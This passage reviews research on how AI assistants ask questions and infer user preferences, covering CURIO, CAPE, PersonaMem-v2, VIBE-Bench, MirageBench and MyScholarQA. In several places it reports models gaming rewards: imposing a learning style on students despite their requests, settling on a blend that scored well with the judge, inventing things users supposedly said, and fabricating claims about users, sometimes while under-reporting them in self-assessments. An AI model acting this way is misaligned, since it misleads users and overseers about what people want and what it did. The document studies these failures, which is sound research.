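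Let $b_t(u)$ be the probability that the user model gives to type $u$ after $t$ turns, and let $u^*$ be the user's real type. The simplest accuracy-based reward for a turn is the rise in the probability of the real type:

$$r_t=b_t(u^*)-b_{t-1}(u^*).$$

Another version uses the difference in logarithms, $\log b_t(u^*)-\log b_{t-1}(u^*)$. A fitness assistant might have four equally common types of user and be talking to someone recovering from an injury.

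| Turn | Assistant asks about | Probability of the real type | Reward | Reward, log version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 25% | – | – |
| 1 | Favourite music | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Past injuries | 70% | 0.45 | 1.03 |
| 3 | Time available | 90% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| **Total** | | | **0.65** | **1.28** |

The question about music earns no reward and the one about injuries earns the most, so training can distinguish them even if the final recommendation is the same. A question that shifted the user model towards the wrong type would earn a negative reward. The log version gives more reward for gains from a low starting point, so a rise from 5% to 10% earns as much as one from 45% to 90%.

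The rewards add up to the final probability minus the initial one, 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, whatever happened in between, so an assistant can't collect extra by confusing the user model and then correcting it. Wan and colleagues connect this to potential-based reward shaping, a result in reinforcement learning which guarantees that bonuses of this form don't change which behaviour is best, though they can make it easier to find. Strictly, the guarantee also requires the running total to return to a fixed value when the conversation ends, which would cancel the 0.65. Without that last step, the assistant is rewarded for identifying the user as a goal in itself.

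Training requires the user's real type, which is known because the users are simulated. Once trained, the assistant converses with users without needing a label for their type.

### Rewarding certainty instead of accuracy

A developer could do without labels by rewarding increases in the user model's certainty, measured by the fall in the entropy of its probabilities. Wan's team tried this and found that it can teach the assistant to impose a type on the user.

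Wan and colleagues saw the problem with rewarding certainty in a simulated classroom, where some students prefer to learn through stories and others through hands-on activities. Suppose the user model starts at 50–50 and, with a student who likes stories, becomes 90% sure that the student prefers hands-on work. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the certainty reward is 0.53, while the accuracy reward is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. Assistants trained for certainty did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. Even after a student had asked for stories, the assistant insisted on hands-on teaching, which Wan and colleagues call "controlling behavior".

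Ordinary training had a similar fault when the model that scored the conversations did not know the student's type. The teacher settled on a blend it called a "role-playing video", which was neither student's preferred style but scored well. In the CAPE experiments, the questioner trained by reinforcement learning found another loophole. When the simulated user was talkative and cooperative, the questioner made up earlier statements by the user, and the user accepted them, whereas a real person would presumably object.

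### The exercise and education tasks

In the exercise task, the assistant asks a simulated user about their circumstances and then recommends a fitness strategy. The user's profile determines which strategy is right. The model succeeded 54% of the time before reinforcement learning, 68.5% after ordinary training on whole conversations, and up to 87.5% with CURIO's curiosity reward.

Wan and colleagues also found that the ordinary model's performance dropped more than CURIO's on users it had not trained with. They suggest that the ordinary model had memorised links between superficial details and strategies, whereas CURIO had learned to ask questions that distinguish between user types. The success rate counts only the final recommendation, so it doesn't show how early in the conversation the assistant worked out the user's type.

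This task suits the method well because it consists almost entirely of identifying the user. Teaching is a better test of side effects, because a teacher who keeps probing for a student's learning style may teach less. Gemini, Google's language model, compared pairs of conversations for personalisation and overall quality. Every accuracy-based reward improved personalisation significantly, but several lowered quality. The rewards based on differences between turns did less damage than the others, and the log version was rated significantly higher for quality than ordinary training. The choice of formula therefore matters in practice, although one language model played the student and another judged the lesson.

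### Inferring the answers to questions nobody asked

CAPE doesn't use reinforcement learning. It first learns how preferences are related from the complete profiles of other users. For a new user, it keeps a posterior over a hidden user vector and picks the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about that vector. Each answer updates its estimate of every preference, including those it never asks about.

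Bose and colleagues illustrate this with two users who ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. Both are first asked about conversational tone. CAPE next asks the first user, who strongly wants it, about humour, and the second, who strongly dislikes it, about formal definitions. After five questions, it has found all three of each user's preferences. The questioner trained by reinforcement learning asks both users about academic citations next, and finds one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

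The learned correlations matter more than the choice of questions. Five well-chosen questions closed 24% of the gap between the average profile and the true one, and five random questions closed 21%. Without the correlations, asking questions barely improved on the average profile, because each user cared about only two to four of the fifteen qualities and most questions asked about the others.

CAPE has about 12,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion for the trained language model, and it matched that model's results with 2.5 to more than 15 times fewer questions. But CAPE needs a fixed list of qualities and complete profiles from many earlier users. CURIO's assistant can ask about anything, although its user model also needs a list of types. Bose's team did not include CURIO in their comparison, so it is unclear whether a reward after every turn would have closed the gap.

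### A user who answers only what is asked

The benchmark by Tsaknakis and colleagues tests how well models without special training discover hidden information. GPT-4o plays a user who answers truthfully and briefly but volunteers nothing. The assistant asks one question per turn and, after each answer, writes a full response outside the conversation. A judge, also GPT-4o, checks whether the response satisfies all of the user's hidden preferences. The conversation ends in success if it does, and otherwise continues up to a fixed limit.

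There are three tasks:

- In *20 Questions*, the assistant has up to twenty yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden object, such as an animal or a landmark.
- In *personalised question answering*, the user asks for advice and has one to three hidden preferences. The limit is ten turns.
- In *personalised summarisation*, the assistant summarises a text for a user with hidden preferences, three in the standard version, again within ten turns.

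The assistants were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Knowing the category of the object gave them a better prior and raised their average win rate across all models and topics from 40% to 82%. When the object was a fruit, Claude 3.5 Haiku won 90% of games if it knew the category and 7% if it did not. Animals were the exception, because most of the assistants opened by asking whether the object was alive, which ruled out many other possibilities.

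The next table shows success rates for question answering, averaged over the four assistants.

| Topic | One preference | Two preferences | Three preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| Personal finance | 83% | 76% | 81% |
| Pet ownership | 86% | 76% | 69% |
| Travel and restaurants | 83% | 43% | 39% |
| Shopping | 62% | 42% | 32% |

The highest and lowest figures in this table match the paper's headline range of 32% to 98%. Individual models varied more, with Qwen satisfying three shopping preferences only 17% of the time. Each topic had ten users, so small differences between cells mean little, but the topic clearly mattered more than the model. On summaries, the average was 77% with two preferences and 70% with three.

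### How narrow questions delay the discovery

In the Mumbai restaurant conversation, GPT-4o-mini needed three questions to find out that the user avoids spicy food, and Qwen needed five. Both asked about cuisine first. GPT-4o-mini then asked about fine or casual dining, and then about diet. Qwen followed up on the user's interest in authentic Indian dishes, asking which region, then which dishes from that region, then which festivals the user would be in town for.

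Each of Qwen's questions followed naturally from the previous answer. But a question about Maharashtra's dishes only helps choose among one region's restaurants, while a question about diet can rule out restaurants from every region. The simulated user added to the problem because it had to improvise when it had no instructions, and its made-up interests gave Qwen more to ask about. A real visitor might have said they had no idea which region they wanted to try.

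Mistral's conversation shows a different problem. The user told it about the spicy food in answer to its fourth question, but the conversation went on to a fifth, so its response after the fourth had presumably failed. Across the question-answering task, the most common errors were losing track of a preference the user had already revealed and applying one only partially. Su and Healey (2026) found a similar pattern on another benchmark in *Clarification Is Not Enough*. Fine-tuning quickly taught models when to ask and when to answer, but their final answers were much less accurate, even when they had correctly decided whether to ask.

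Much of the difficulty also comes from the user's passivity. In a variant of the summarisation task, the assistant showed a draft with each question, and the user could comment on it instead of answering. The average success rate for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 73% to 95%. Tsaknakis and colleagues consider such engaged users unrealistic, but people who edit drafts in a writing assistant do something similar. Showing a draft may therefore sometimes be more useful than asking another question.

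### The judge that ends the conversation

A deployed assistant has no judge to signal when its response is good enough, so it has to decide whether to stop, and it can stop too early or too late. In the benchmark, the assistant doesn't have to make this decision, and it gets a new attempt after every answer. A single pass counts as success, even if the assistant would have forgotten the preference two turns later.

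Repeated attempts also make the judge's mistakes matter more. If the judge wrongly passed one flawed response in ten, and its mistakes were independent, an assistant that never discovered anything would still succeed 65% of the time within ten turns. The real error rate is unknown. When three Claude models checked GPT-4o's judging, a majority agreed that it had followed its instructions in 74% of conversations.

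The medical results suggest that some successes did not come from asking questions. With three hidden preferences, Mistral succeeded 93% of the time and its conversations averaged 2.3 turns, counting each failure as ten turns, so its successful conversations averaged fewer than two. One answer can reveal several preferences, but some responses probably met a preference by default or were accepted by a lenient judge. Testing responses written before any question would have shown how often this happens, but the benchmark did not include such a test.

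All four assistants were small or are now old, so their success rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Stronger models may still have this problem. In the shopping test by Saracay and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and its simulated user found the right item through conversation far less often than the model did when given the full preferences at the start.

### Real people and their patience

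Real users can stop answering whenever they like, so an assistant should ask its most valuable questions first. Pranav M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to do this for image requests. They split detailed image descriptions into separate details and hid some of them. A language model wrote a short request from the remaining details. The assistant then questioned a simulated user who knew the full description but might run out of patience at any point, and wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of the hidden details that this description contained.

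CURIO rewards an assistant for working out what type of person it is talking to, while this method rewards it for what appears in the result, so knowledge that the assistant never uses earns no reward. This addresses the fault that Su and Healey found, at least during training.

The researchers then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions. Participants wrote their own requests, tried to reproduce a reference image and decided for themselves when to stop. Compared with the untrained model, the trained assistant helped them match the image significantly better, with significantly fewer questions and in less time. This is the best evidence so far that learning to question simulated users carries over to real ones. However, participants could find the answer to almost any question in the reference image, which made their role easier. The sweater shoppers in Saracay's study,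 by contrast, often could not state a preference until they had seen examples.

Questions can also have a downside that users don't notice. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences, and the other half got a response straight away. Each person saw three responses, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, a user who needs a smart lock within a week might say they want someone else to install it, and the assistant might recommend an installer who comes too late.

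Participants who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt that it understood them better. They also spent less time checking its responses, asked for fewer changes and accepted more responses unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to miss a broken requirement when it concerned something the assistant had asked about. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a survey about trust would not have shown that they were checking less. Most participants had said that they always or often check details when they work with AI.

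The experiment does not separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting a more personal response, because the assistant also used the answers in its responses. Zheng and colleagues chose this design because the two occur together in ordinary use. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether an assistant that asks questions gives the right response.

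## PersonaMem-v2, VIBE-Bench and MirageBench: what models infer from conversations

An assistant can also learn about people without asking them questions. Someone who wants an email polished may paste in a draft that mentions a vegetarian lunch, a sick dog and a thesis deadline. If the assistant keeps its past conversations, it can infer a profile of the user from such details. It may miss a preference that the conversations reveal, or infer one that the user does not have. Three recent benchmarks measure these errors on simulated users.

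### Preferences hidden in everyday requests

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, created 1,000 simulated users with more than 20,000 preferences between them. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, expanded a short description of each user into a full biography, including work, relationships, values and health. For each preference, it then wrote a conversation of two to six turns in which the user wants help with something else, such as an email or a translation, and the preference comes out along the way. Joined together, a user's conversations make a history of up to 32,000 tokens. A longer version adds unrelated coding and mathematics to reach 128,000. (*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which draws on the benchmark, counts 953 users with complete 32,000-token histories.)

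Some of the material is deliberately misleading. Users paste in messages that other people wrote, try out hypothetical cases, change their minds or ask the assistant to forget something. Their preferences also vary in how well they fit a stereotype. To measure this fit, the team showed the model a preference on its own, had it guess what kind of person would hold that preference, and compared the guess with the actual user.

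Each test question is a new request at the end of the history. For example, an old email might mention that pollen makes the user sneeze, and the user now asks for spring weekend ideas. The model picks from four answers that all suggest pleasant outings, only one of which avoids long grass. In a second format, the model writes its own answer, and three copies of GPT-5-Chat judge whether it reflects the user's preference.

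GPT-5 also filtered the questions. It removed any that a model could answer without the history, any whose correct option did not reflect the user's preference, any with a wrong option that did reflect it, and any with untidy formatting. Only about 30% remained, which left 5,000 for testing and 20,000 for training and validation. The first filter should keep the generic baseline close to 25%, the score for guessing. The study has no true-profile baseline, but given the filters, a model told the preference would probably answer nearly every question correctly. GPT-5 wrote the users, the questions and the answers, so a correct answer is one that matches GPT-5's prediction of what such a user would like.

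### Two ranges for the same models

The abstract of *PersonaMem-v2* reports 37–48% accuracy for leading models, while the text reports 40–55% for the GPT-5 family. The ranges cover different models and question formats. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reprints individual scores from the original study, apparently for the four-option format.

| Model | 32,000-token history | 128,000-token history |
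|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 48.7% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 45.6% | 41.4% |
| o4-mini | – | 38.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | – | 37.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | – | 33.9% |

Without GPT-5-nano, the four-option scores in the table run from 37.5% to 48.7%, which is the abstract's 37–48% range with the decimals dropped. The 40–55% range also includes free-text answers, which must account for its upper end because no four-option score is above 48.7%. GPT-5-nano scored 33.9%, below both ranges.

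Jiang, Yuan and colleagues conclude that models struggle with reasoning about the clues, not with handling a long history, because removing the coding and mathematics from it brought no significant improvement. In the reprinted scores, however, GPT-5-Chat improved by 4.2 points and GPT-5-mini by 4.6. If each score covers all 5,000 questions, differences of that size are very unlikely to be due to chance. Still, both models got more than half the questions wrong with the short history, so length explains only a small part of the problem.

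### A trained memory of 2,000 tokens

The same team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 18,000 questions about users who do not appear in the test. They used reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each question. Four fifths of the questions had four options and the rest called for free text. A version trained on free text alone scored 18.2 points lower than the mixed version on four-option questions and 3.7 points lower even on free text.

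With the whole history in its input, the small trained model scored 53.8% on four-option questions and 56.0% on free text, compared with 45.6% and 46.2% for GPT-5-Chat. But the small model was trained on thousands of questions from the same generator, and GPT-5-Chat was not. The result is good evidence that the conversations contain more usable information than GPT-5-Chat extracted, but weak evidence that the small model would make better inferences about a real person.

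A second version never sees the whole history at once. It reads pieces of up to 5,000 tokens and, after each piece, rewrites a plain-English description of the user that may not exceed 2,048 tokens:

$$M_i = f(C_i, M_{i-1}).$$

Here $C_i$ is the latest piece of the history, $M_{i-1}$ is the old description, $M_i$ is the new one and $f$ is the language model. The model updates the description without seeing the user's later requests, so it has to select which details to keep in the limited space. For example, one description records an interest in cooking and photography and a mild pollen allergy. The model answers the final request using only the last description. This version scored 55.2% on four-option questions and 60.7% on free text, better than the version with the full history.

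The team's figure of 16 times fewer input tokens compares the 2,000-token description with the 32,000-token history. It leaves out the tokens the model reads to write the description, up to about 48,000 over eight updates. For a single question, the memory therefore uses more tokens than the full history. It uses fewer in total from the second question on, and a regular user would ask many.

*Disentangling Long-Term Memory* reports 62.9% accuracy with the same small model and a memory made of vectors instead of text. It reports a 7.7-point lead over the written memory, but that figure uses the written memory's score on four-option questions. The paper describes its own methods as writing free-form answers, and against the written memory's free-text score the lead would be about two points. With the longer history, the vector memory's accuracy fell to 51.9%. Users also can't read or correct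 the vectors, which they could do with the written description.

### Users who defy the stereotype

Accuracy depended strongly on the kind of preference. These are averages over the six OpenAI models.

| Kind of preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fits a stereotype of the user | 48.9% |
| Neutral | 41.6% |
| Contradicts a stereotype | 33.0% |
| Stayed the same | 40.1% |
| Changed during the history | 35.4% |
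| The user's own | 42.1% |
| Someone else's | 17.5% |

Some of the fall for preferences that contradict a stereotype would occur even with perfect reasoning. A single clue may not outweigh what is typical of the group, as with the minority who prefer short answers in the population with a 91–9 split, so a system needs more evidence to infer an unusual user's preferences correctly.

In PersonaMem-v2, though, GPT-5 wrote each conversation to reveal a particular preference, so the clues should usually be stronger than a passing remark. A model that still follows the stereotype has probably missed the clue or given it too little weight. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues also think the models are relying on what is common in the population.

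A changed preference leaves conflicting evidence. For instance, a user might ask for vegetarian recipes for months, then take up a fitness routine and want high-protein meals. The system has to recognise that the later request replaces the earlier ones. If it applied Bayes' rule for a fixed profile, it would weight all clues equally, whatever their date, and might infer the old preference because that one has left more clues. However, the measured difference is only 4.7 points, and the score for changed preferences has a margin of ±10.5 points, so the evidence that change itself causes the difficulty is weak.

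The 17.5% accuracy for other people's preferences is even lower than the 25% that guessing would achieve on four-option questions. The models used the clues but attributed them to the wrong person, and so invented preferences for the user. For example, the user might have pasted in a friend's message for translation, and the model then treats the friend's tastes as the user's.

### Newer models and real diaries

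All six of those models are now old. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of newer ones, but it uses diaries instead of conversations. In it, 42 people logged their meals, work, exercise, shopping and other activities for 28 to 44 days. They also answered 100 four-option questions about their preferences, and 54 models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, had to predict the answers. Given only the log, the best model was right 55.0% of the time.

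Adding a description of the person and a summary of their survey answers raised the best score to 73.2%. The summary was deliberately vague and named no question or option, so the models still had to combine it with the log. Perfect accuracy is probably impossible, because people don't always give the same answer when asked a survey question twice.

The participants were real, but about half the logged events were synthetic. Zhang and colleagues added these to fill gaps in the diaries, and designed some of them to hint at the survey answers. Without those hints, accuracy in the easiest condition fell by 3 to 6 points. The scores are not comparable with those on PersonaMem-v2, which has different questions and far more explicit clues about each preference.

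### When the evidence and the preference concern different things

In PersonaMem-v2, an email about food may reveal a taste in food. A system can often find the relevant passage by searching the history for text that resembles the new request. Jiang, Deng and colleagues designed VIBE-Bench for cases where no such passage exists. They distinguish three kinds of preference reasoning:

- *Explicit extraction.* The user has stated the preference, and the system only has to find it.
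- *Implicit reasoning within one area.* The user keeps choosing meat-free recipes and now wants a restaurant. The system has to generalise, but both the evidence and the request are about food.
- *Implicit reasoning across areas.* The user has talked about work and sport and now wants help after a quarrel. The system has to infer something about their personality and use it to choose a way of coping.

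They write reasoning across areas as a chain:

$$p_0 \to p_* \xrightarrow{\ \phi\ } r_0 \to r_*.$$

The system infers a personality trait $p_*$ from the conversations $p_0$. The mapping $\phi$ links that trait to a set of suitable coping strategies $r_0$, and the system picks the strategy $r_*$ that best fits the event. The conversations contain no information about $\phi$, so the system has to get the mapping from psychology or from other users.

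The benchmark has 3,504 simulated users, each with two to four past conversations about work and hobbies. In the first task, the user describes a distressing event. The model chooses one of eight strategies, such as reappraisal (seeing the event in a better light), problem solving or social support, and writes a reply based on it. The correct strategy depends on the user's strongest trait among the Big Five, the standard dimensions of personality. In the second task, the model infers the user's occupation and answers yes or no to whether the user's hobbies match the kind of interests that suit that occupation, so the task tests the chain of reasoning more than any preference.

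The researchers tested six open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 8 to 235 billion parameters, and fine-tuned six smaller ones. The table shows average accuracy on 128 test users with hand-checked data.

| Method | Correct strategy | Job and hobbies |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 21.5% | 50.0% |
| Full history in the prompt | 18.4% | 60.8% |
| Written summary of the user | 24.2% | 62.2% |
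| Retrieval by shared words | 21.5% | 55.5% |
| Retrieval by similar meaning | 22.7% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 18.0% | 84.0% |

Retrieval barely helped with strategies, as expected from the design, because nothing in the history resembles a request for comfort. A written summary did slightly better, but no method did well. Social support is the correct strategy for 883 of the 3,504 users in the full dataset. If the test users are similar, a system that recommended it to everyone would score about 25%, higher than any average in the table.

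Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the second task to 84% but hurt performance on the first. There, the replies shared far more wording with the reference replies than before, but they used the correct strategy less often than replies from models with no history. The models had learned to imitate the reference replies without learning when to use each strategy. The personality information was available, because models that the team trained specifically to name the trait got it right more than 96% of the time.

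To find which step fails, Jiang, Deng and colleagues supplied parts of the chain. Models fine-tuned on versions with an explicitly stated preference got everything right. Stating the user's trait raised strategy accuracy only from about 18% to between 21% and 22%. Also removing the need to choose among suitable strategies raised it to 57% for one model and 68% for the other. They conclude that the mapping from trait to strategy is the main bottleneck. Their results also point to the last step, fitting the strategy to the event, since removing it added 27 to 46 points. That step depends on which suitable strategy GPT-5-mini picked when it wrote the reference reply, and another sensible adviser might have picked a different one.

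Training models on worked examples of the whole chain raised accuracy by 44 points on the first task and 8 on the second. The models could therefore apply the mapping once it was spelled out, but they did not discover it from about 2,500 users' requests and replies.

### What is true on average and what one person wants

It is less clear whether the models should have discovered it. VIBE-Bench takes its correct answers from its own table of traits and strategies, which draws on a 2019 meta-analysis by Barańczuk. *Personality traits and emotion regulation* (Hughes, Kratsiotis and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the meta-analysis's correlations, most of which are small. Neuroticism, the tendency towards strong and lasting negative emotions, has a correlation of 0.31 with avoidance, and conscientiousness has one of 0.29 with problem solving. The correlation between openness and acceptance is only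 0.02, yet acceptance is the correct strategy for 199 of VIBE-Bench's 684 users who are high in openness. Social support and distraction, the correct strategies for a third of all users, are not among the correlations, so the table must rely on other evidence for them.

Even a correlation of 0.31 is weak evidence about an individual. If neuroticism and avoidance both follow normal distributions, about 60% of people with above-average neuroticism also use avoidance more than average. In VIBE-Bench, the correct strategy for all 713 users high in neuroticism is either avoidance or suppression, which means pushing unwanted thoughts away, so a model can score well on these users only by treating a modest tendency as if it held for everyone.

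The correlations also describe what people do when they are upset, which may differ from what they want an assistant to suggest. Hughes and colleagues write that people high in neuroticism tend to use "maladaptive strategies". Someone who always avoids difficult conversations may want help having one. In VIBE-Bench, "stay away from it" would count as the personalised answer and a plan for the conversation would count as a mistake.

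Personality sometimes affects what people want. Hughes and colleagues describe experiments by Tamir in which people high in neuroticism wanted to feel more worried before a test, while extraverts wanted to feel happier. If someone fears failure, worry can help them prepare. But this preference is specific to one situation, and it would be a poor guide to what the same person wants after a quarrel.

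The link is best used as a prior until better evidence is available. In the example above, high neuroticism raises the odds that a person is a heavy user of avoidance from even to about 1.5 to 1. In the brief-or-detailed population, a single choice by the user changes the odds by a factor of four. One relevant choice, or an answer to one question, should therefore outweigh the personality trait. Jiang, Deng and colleagues largely agree. They call their mappings "weak priors" that should not override what users say they want, and warn that applying them too confidently could lead to stereotyping.

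### Three facts and a hundred thousand claims

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measured how much models say about users without evidence. Its benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 simulated users with 15 attributes each, but the model receives only three facts about each user. One user, Alex, works as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee. The model then carries out six requests, such as recommending a birthday present or writing a dating profile.

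Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the models tested, extracted every claim about the user from the responses and sorted each into one of four classes. The examples come from different users.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates a fact | Enjoys rock climbing, from "I went rock climbing last weekend and it was amazing!" |
| Reasonable | One step of common sense beyond the facts | Might be a night owl, from watching anime until 4 am |
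| Stereotype | Relies on what is typical of a group | Has a modern, functional apartment, because the user is a software engineer |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts | Wants to meet someone with a passion for adventure, from rock climbing and a cat |

Stereotyped and fabricated claims both count as unsupported. Across 12 models and 143,616 claims, the unsupported share ranged from 35% to 49%. On average, 26% of claims were grounded, about a third were reasonable, 10% were stereotypes and 31% were fabricated. A human annotator who could not see the judge's labels agreed with the judge on whether a claim was supported in 95% of a sample of 400, which is reassuring, although only one annotator checked the labels.

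In MirageBench, users who defied stereotypes received fewer unsupported claims than users who fitted them (37% compared with 45%), and this was true for all 12 models. The result is compatible with PersonaMem-v2, where preferences that contradicted a stereotype were the hardest to get right, because the two benchmarks measure different errors. One of the unusual users in MirageBench is a kindergarten teacher who knits and has just deadlifted 500 pounds. Facts like these leave a model with fewer clichés to add, but they don't help it infer a preference from a single subtle clue.

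### True guesses and tasks that demand invention

A claim counts as unsupported even if it is true. Alex's full profile includes a love of cooking Italian food, but none of the three facts mentions it, so the judge would class a claim that Alex loves cooking Italian food as fabricated. This rule is reasonable because a deployed system has no hidden profile to check against, and a lucky guess doesn't show good judgment. But it means the share of unsupported claims is not an error rate. The judge also recorded whether each claim was correct, but Sun and colleagues do not report how many of the unsupported claims were true.

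The task made a larger difference than the model.

| Request | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|
| Describe what you think my home looks like | 57.8% |
| Write a convincing letter of recommendation for me | 48.2% |
| What do you think stresses me out most? | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a city I have never visited | 38.7% |
| Write me a short dating profile | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday present for $100 | 27.0% |

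(The paper's abstract gives the range as 27–59%, slightly higher than the results for each task.)

Some of these requests require the model to invent details. One asks what the model *thinks* the user's home looks like, based only on a job, a hobby and a cat. A hedged answer such as "your apartment probably has a modern design" still counts as a stereotype. The judge also marked as fabricated the claim that a user was planning a weekend trip, although the user had just requested an itinerary. Sun and colleagues accept that their figures are an upper bound for requests like this.

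The letter of recommendation is more troubling, because a new employer would read its claims as facts. The models credited the user with exceptional leadership and with mentoring junior colleagues. They could have left blanks for the user to fill in or asked for real achievements. On the three requests that call for neither a guess nor a recommendation, the pooled share of unsupported claims is about 32%. Requests that invite invention therefore explain some of the headline figure, but the share is still large without them.

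### Can a model tell when it is guessing?

After each response, the model that wrote it also sorted its own claims into the four classes. The table compares the model's classifications with the judge's.

| Model | Unsupported, according to the judge | Unsupported, according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.1% | 20.1% |
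| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.6% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 44.5% | 45.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 40.2% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.1% | 43.2% |

Sun and colleagues point out that the models that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most, with a rank correlation of −0.60. They call the finding exploratory, and the 95% confidence interval (−0.90 to +0.06) includes zero. The correlation also depends heavily on Qwen3-8B, a small model, and GPT-4o-mini, an old one, which approved nearly everything they had written. Without those two, it is only −0.33. The safer conclusion is that models apply the four classes with very different strictness, so developers should not use these self-reports to decide which model is more careful.

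Within a single model, the self-reports were more useful. For 9 of the 12 models, the self-reports distinguished responses with many unsupported claims from those with few, with an AUC of about 0.75 or more (0.5 is chance). A developer could use them to flag a model's riskiest responses for review.

Models also did much better when asked only to list what they could infer from the three facts and to say which items the user had stated. The judge found errors in 0.7% to 4.6% of those items. Listing inferences is easier than writing a persuasive letter, because the model can stop when it has no more evidence. Even so, the contrast suggests that a system should first write down its inferred profile, noting the source of each item, and then write the response from that profile. Sun and colleagues recommend such source labels for stored profiles.

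Guesses about a user can accumulate as a model updates a stored profile. In a small pilot, models updated profiles over eight rounds of conversation with two simulated users, and GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125. The models were instructed to keep old entries unless a new message contradicted them, which explains much of the growth. But GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The researchers found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because of a contradiction.

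The trained memory from PersonaMem-v2 can't grow in this way because it is limited to 2,048 tokens. However, its training rewards only the answer to the final question, so a false entry can lower the score only if that question touches on it.

### Missing a preference or inventing one

A model that guesses more readily could do better on PersonaMem-v2 and worse on MirageBench without understanding people any better. On a four-option question, a wrong guess scores no lower than no answer, so a model should always guess. JARVIS-Bench also gives zero points for abstaining. In MirageBench, a model that only repeated the three facts would make no unsupported claims, but its letter of recommendation would be useless.

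In practice, how bold to be depends on what each error costs. Suppose that acting on a correct inference is worth $b$ to the user, acting on a wrong one costs $c$, and the system gives the inference a probability of $p$. It should act when $pb > (1-p)c$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

A user who may have a pollen allergy might ask for ideas for a spring weekend. A walk away from long grass is much better for someone with an allergy, and nearly as pleasant as other walks for someone without one. If $b$ is nine times $c$, the system should suggest that walk when the probability of an allergy exceeds 10%. The same user might also ask for help with an email to an employer. Mentioning an allergy there adds little if the user has one and could be embarrassing if they don't. If $c$ is nine times $b$, the system should mention the allergy only when the probability exceeds 90%.

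At 40%, then, the same inference should influence the choice of walk but stay out of the email. MirageBench measures only what a response asserts about the user, so it would not detect a good suggestion based on an unstated guess. PersonaMem-v2 would detect the suggestion, but it doesn't count any false statements made alongside it. Simulated users can't show how much either error bothers people, so that evidence has to come from studies such as MyScholarQA, in which real users reported the errors they found.

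## MyScholarQA: what real users say about the profiles inferred for them

Real people can check an inferred profile against what they know about themselves. MyScholarQA, a research assistant for scientists, shows its users the profile it has inferred and lets them correct it. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) first tested the system without users and then interviewed 21 researchers who tried it. The interviews revealed faults that had not shown up in the automatic scores.

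### From five papers to a report

MyScholarQA is a deep research tool, meaning it answers a question by searching for papers and writing a long report with citations. Suppose Noor, who studies how to test question-answering systems, wants to use it.

Noor first picks five papers that reflect her interests, two of her own and three she admires. A language model reads them and writes a profile of 25 one-sentence inferences. These cover what she knows, how she does research, how she writes, whom she writes for and what she believes. One might be "Your papers argue evaluations should move beyond metrics to online studies." Each inference cites passages from the papers, and Noor can edit it or switch it off. She switches off the inference that she is an expert in trivia games, the subject of a paper she admires but didn't write.

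Noor then asks how researchers evaluate AI tutors. Before answering, the system proposes a list of actions. Some depend only on the question, such as adding a section on common metrics. Others also draw on her profile, such as looking for studies with real students or skipping definitions she already knows. She keeps these and rejects a proposal to cover only tutors that use trivia questions.

MyScholarQA turns Noor's question and the remaining actions into several searches, groups the papers it finds into sections and writes the report. It uses a different colour for each action to highlight the passages that carry it out. The profile takes about three minutes to generate and the report about five, but Noor can reuse the profile for every later question.

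### High scores without any users

For the automatic test, Balepur's team paired research questions from an existing benchmark with sets of papers by computer scientists, in 291 combinations. Each simulated user was only a set of papers, so no one could point out a wrong inference. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored most of the results.

The judge found that 97.1% of the inferences in the profiles were consistent with the papers they cited, and that 97.4% of the citations were relevant. The reports from MyScholarQA covered 91.4% of the points that a correct answer should contain, compared with 88.9% for ScholarQA, the system it extends. They also carried out 83.2% of the requested actions, compared with 81.3% for ScholarQA. But ScholarQA had received the same actions in its prompt, so this comparison doesn't show whether personalisation improves a report.

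Given a profile, the judge preferred personalised actions to generic ones 91% to 95% of the time, depending on which language model proposed them. However, 16% to 28% of the personalised actions conflicted with the question, compared with 7% to 11% of the generic ones. Conflicts were more common when the user's papers had little to do with the question. For example, an expert on reasoning models who asks about education may gain little from a report that keeps returning to reasoning models.

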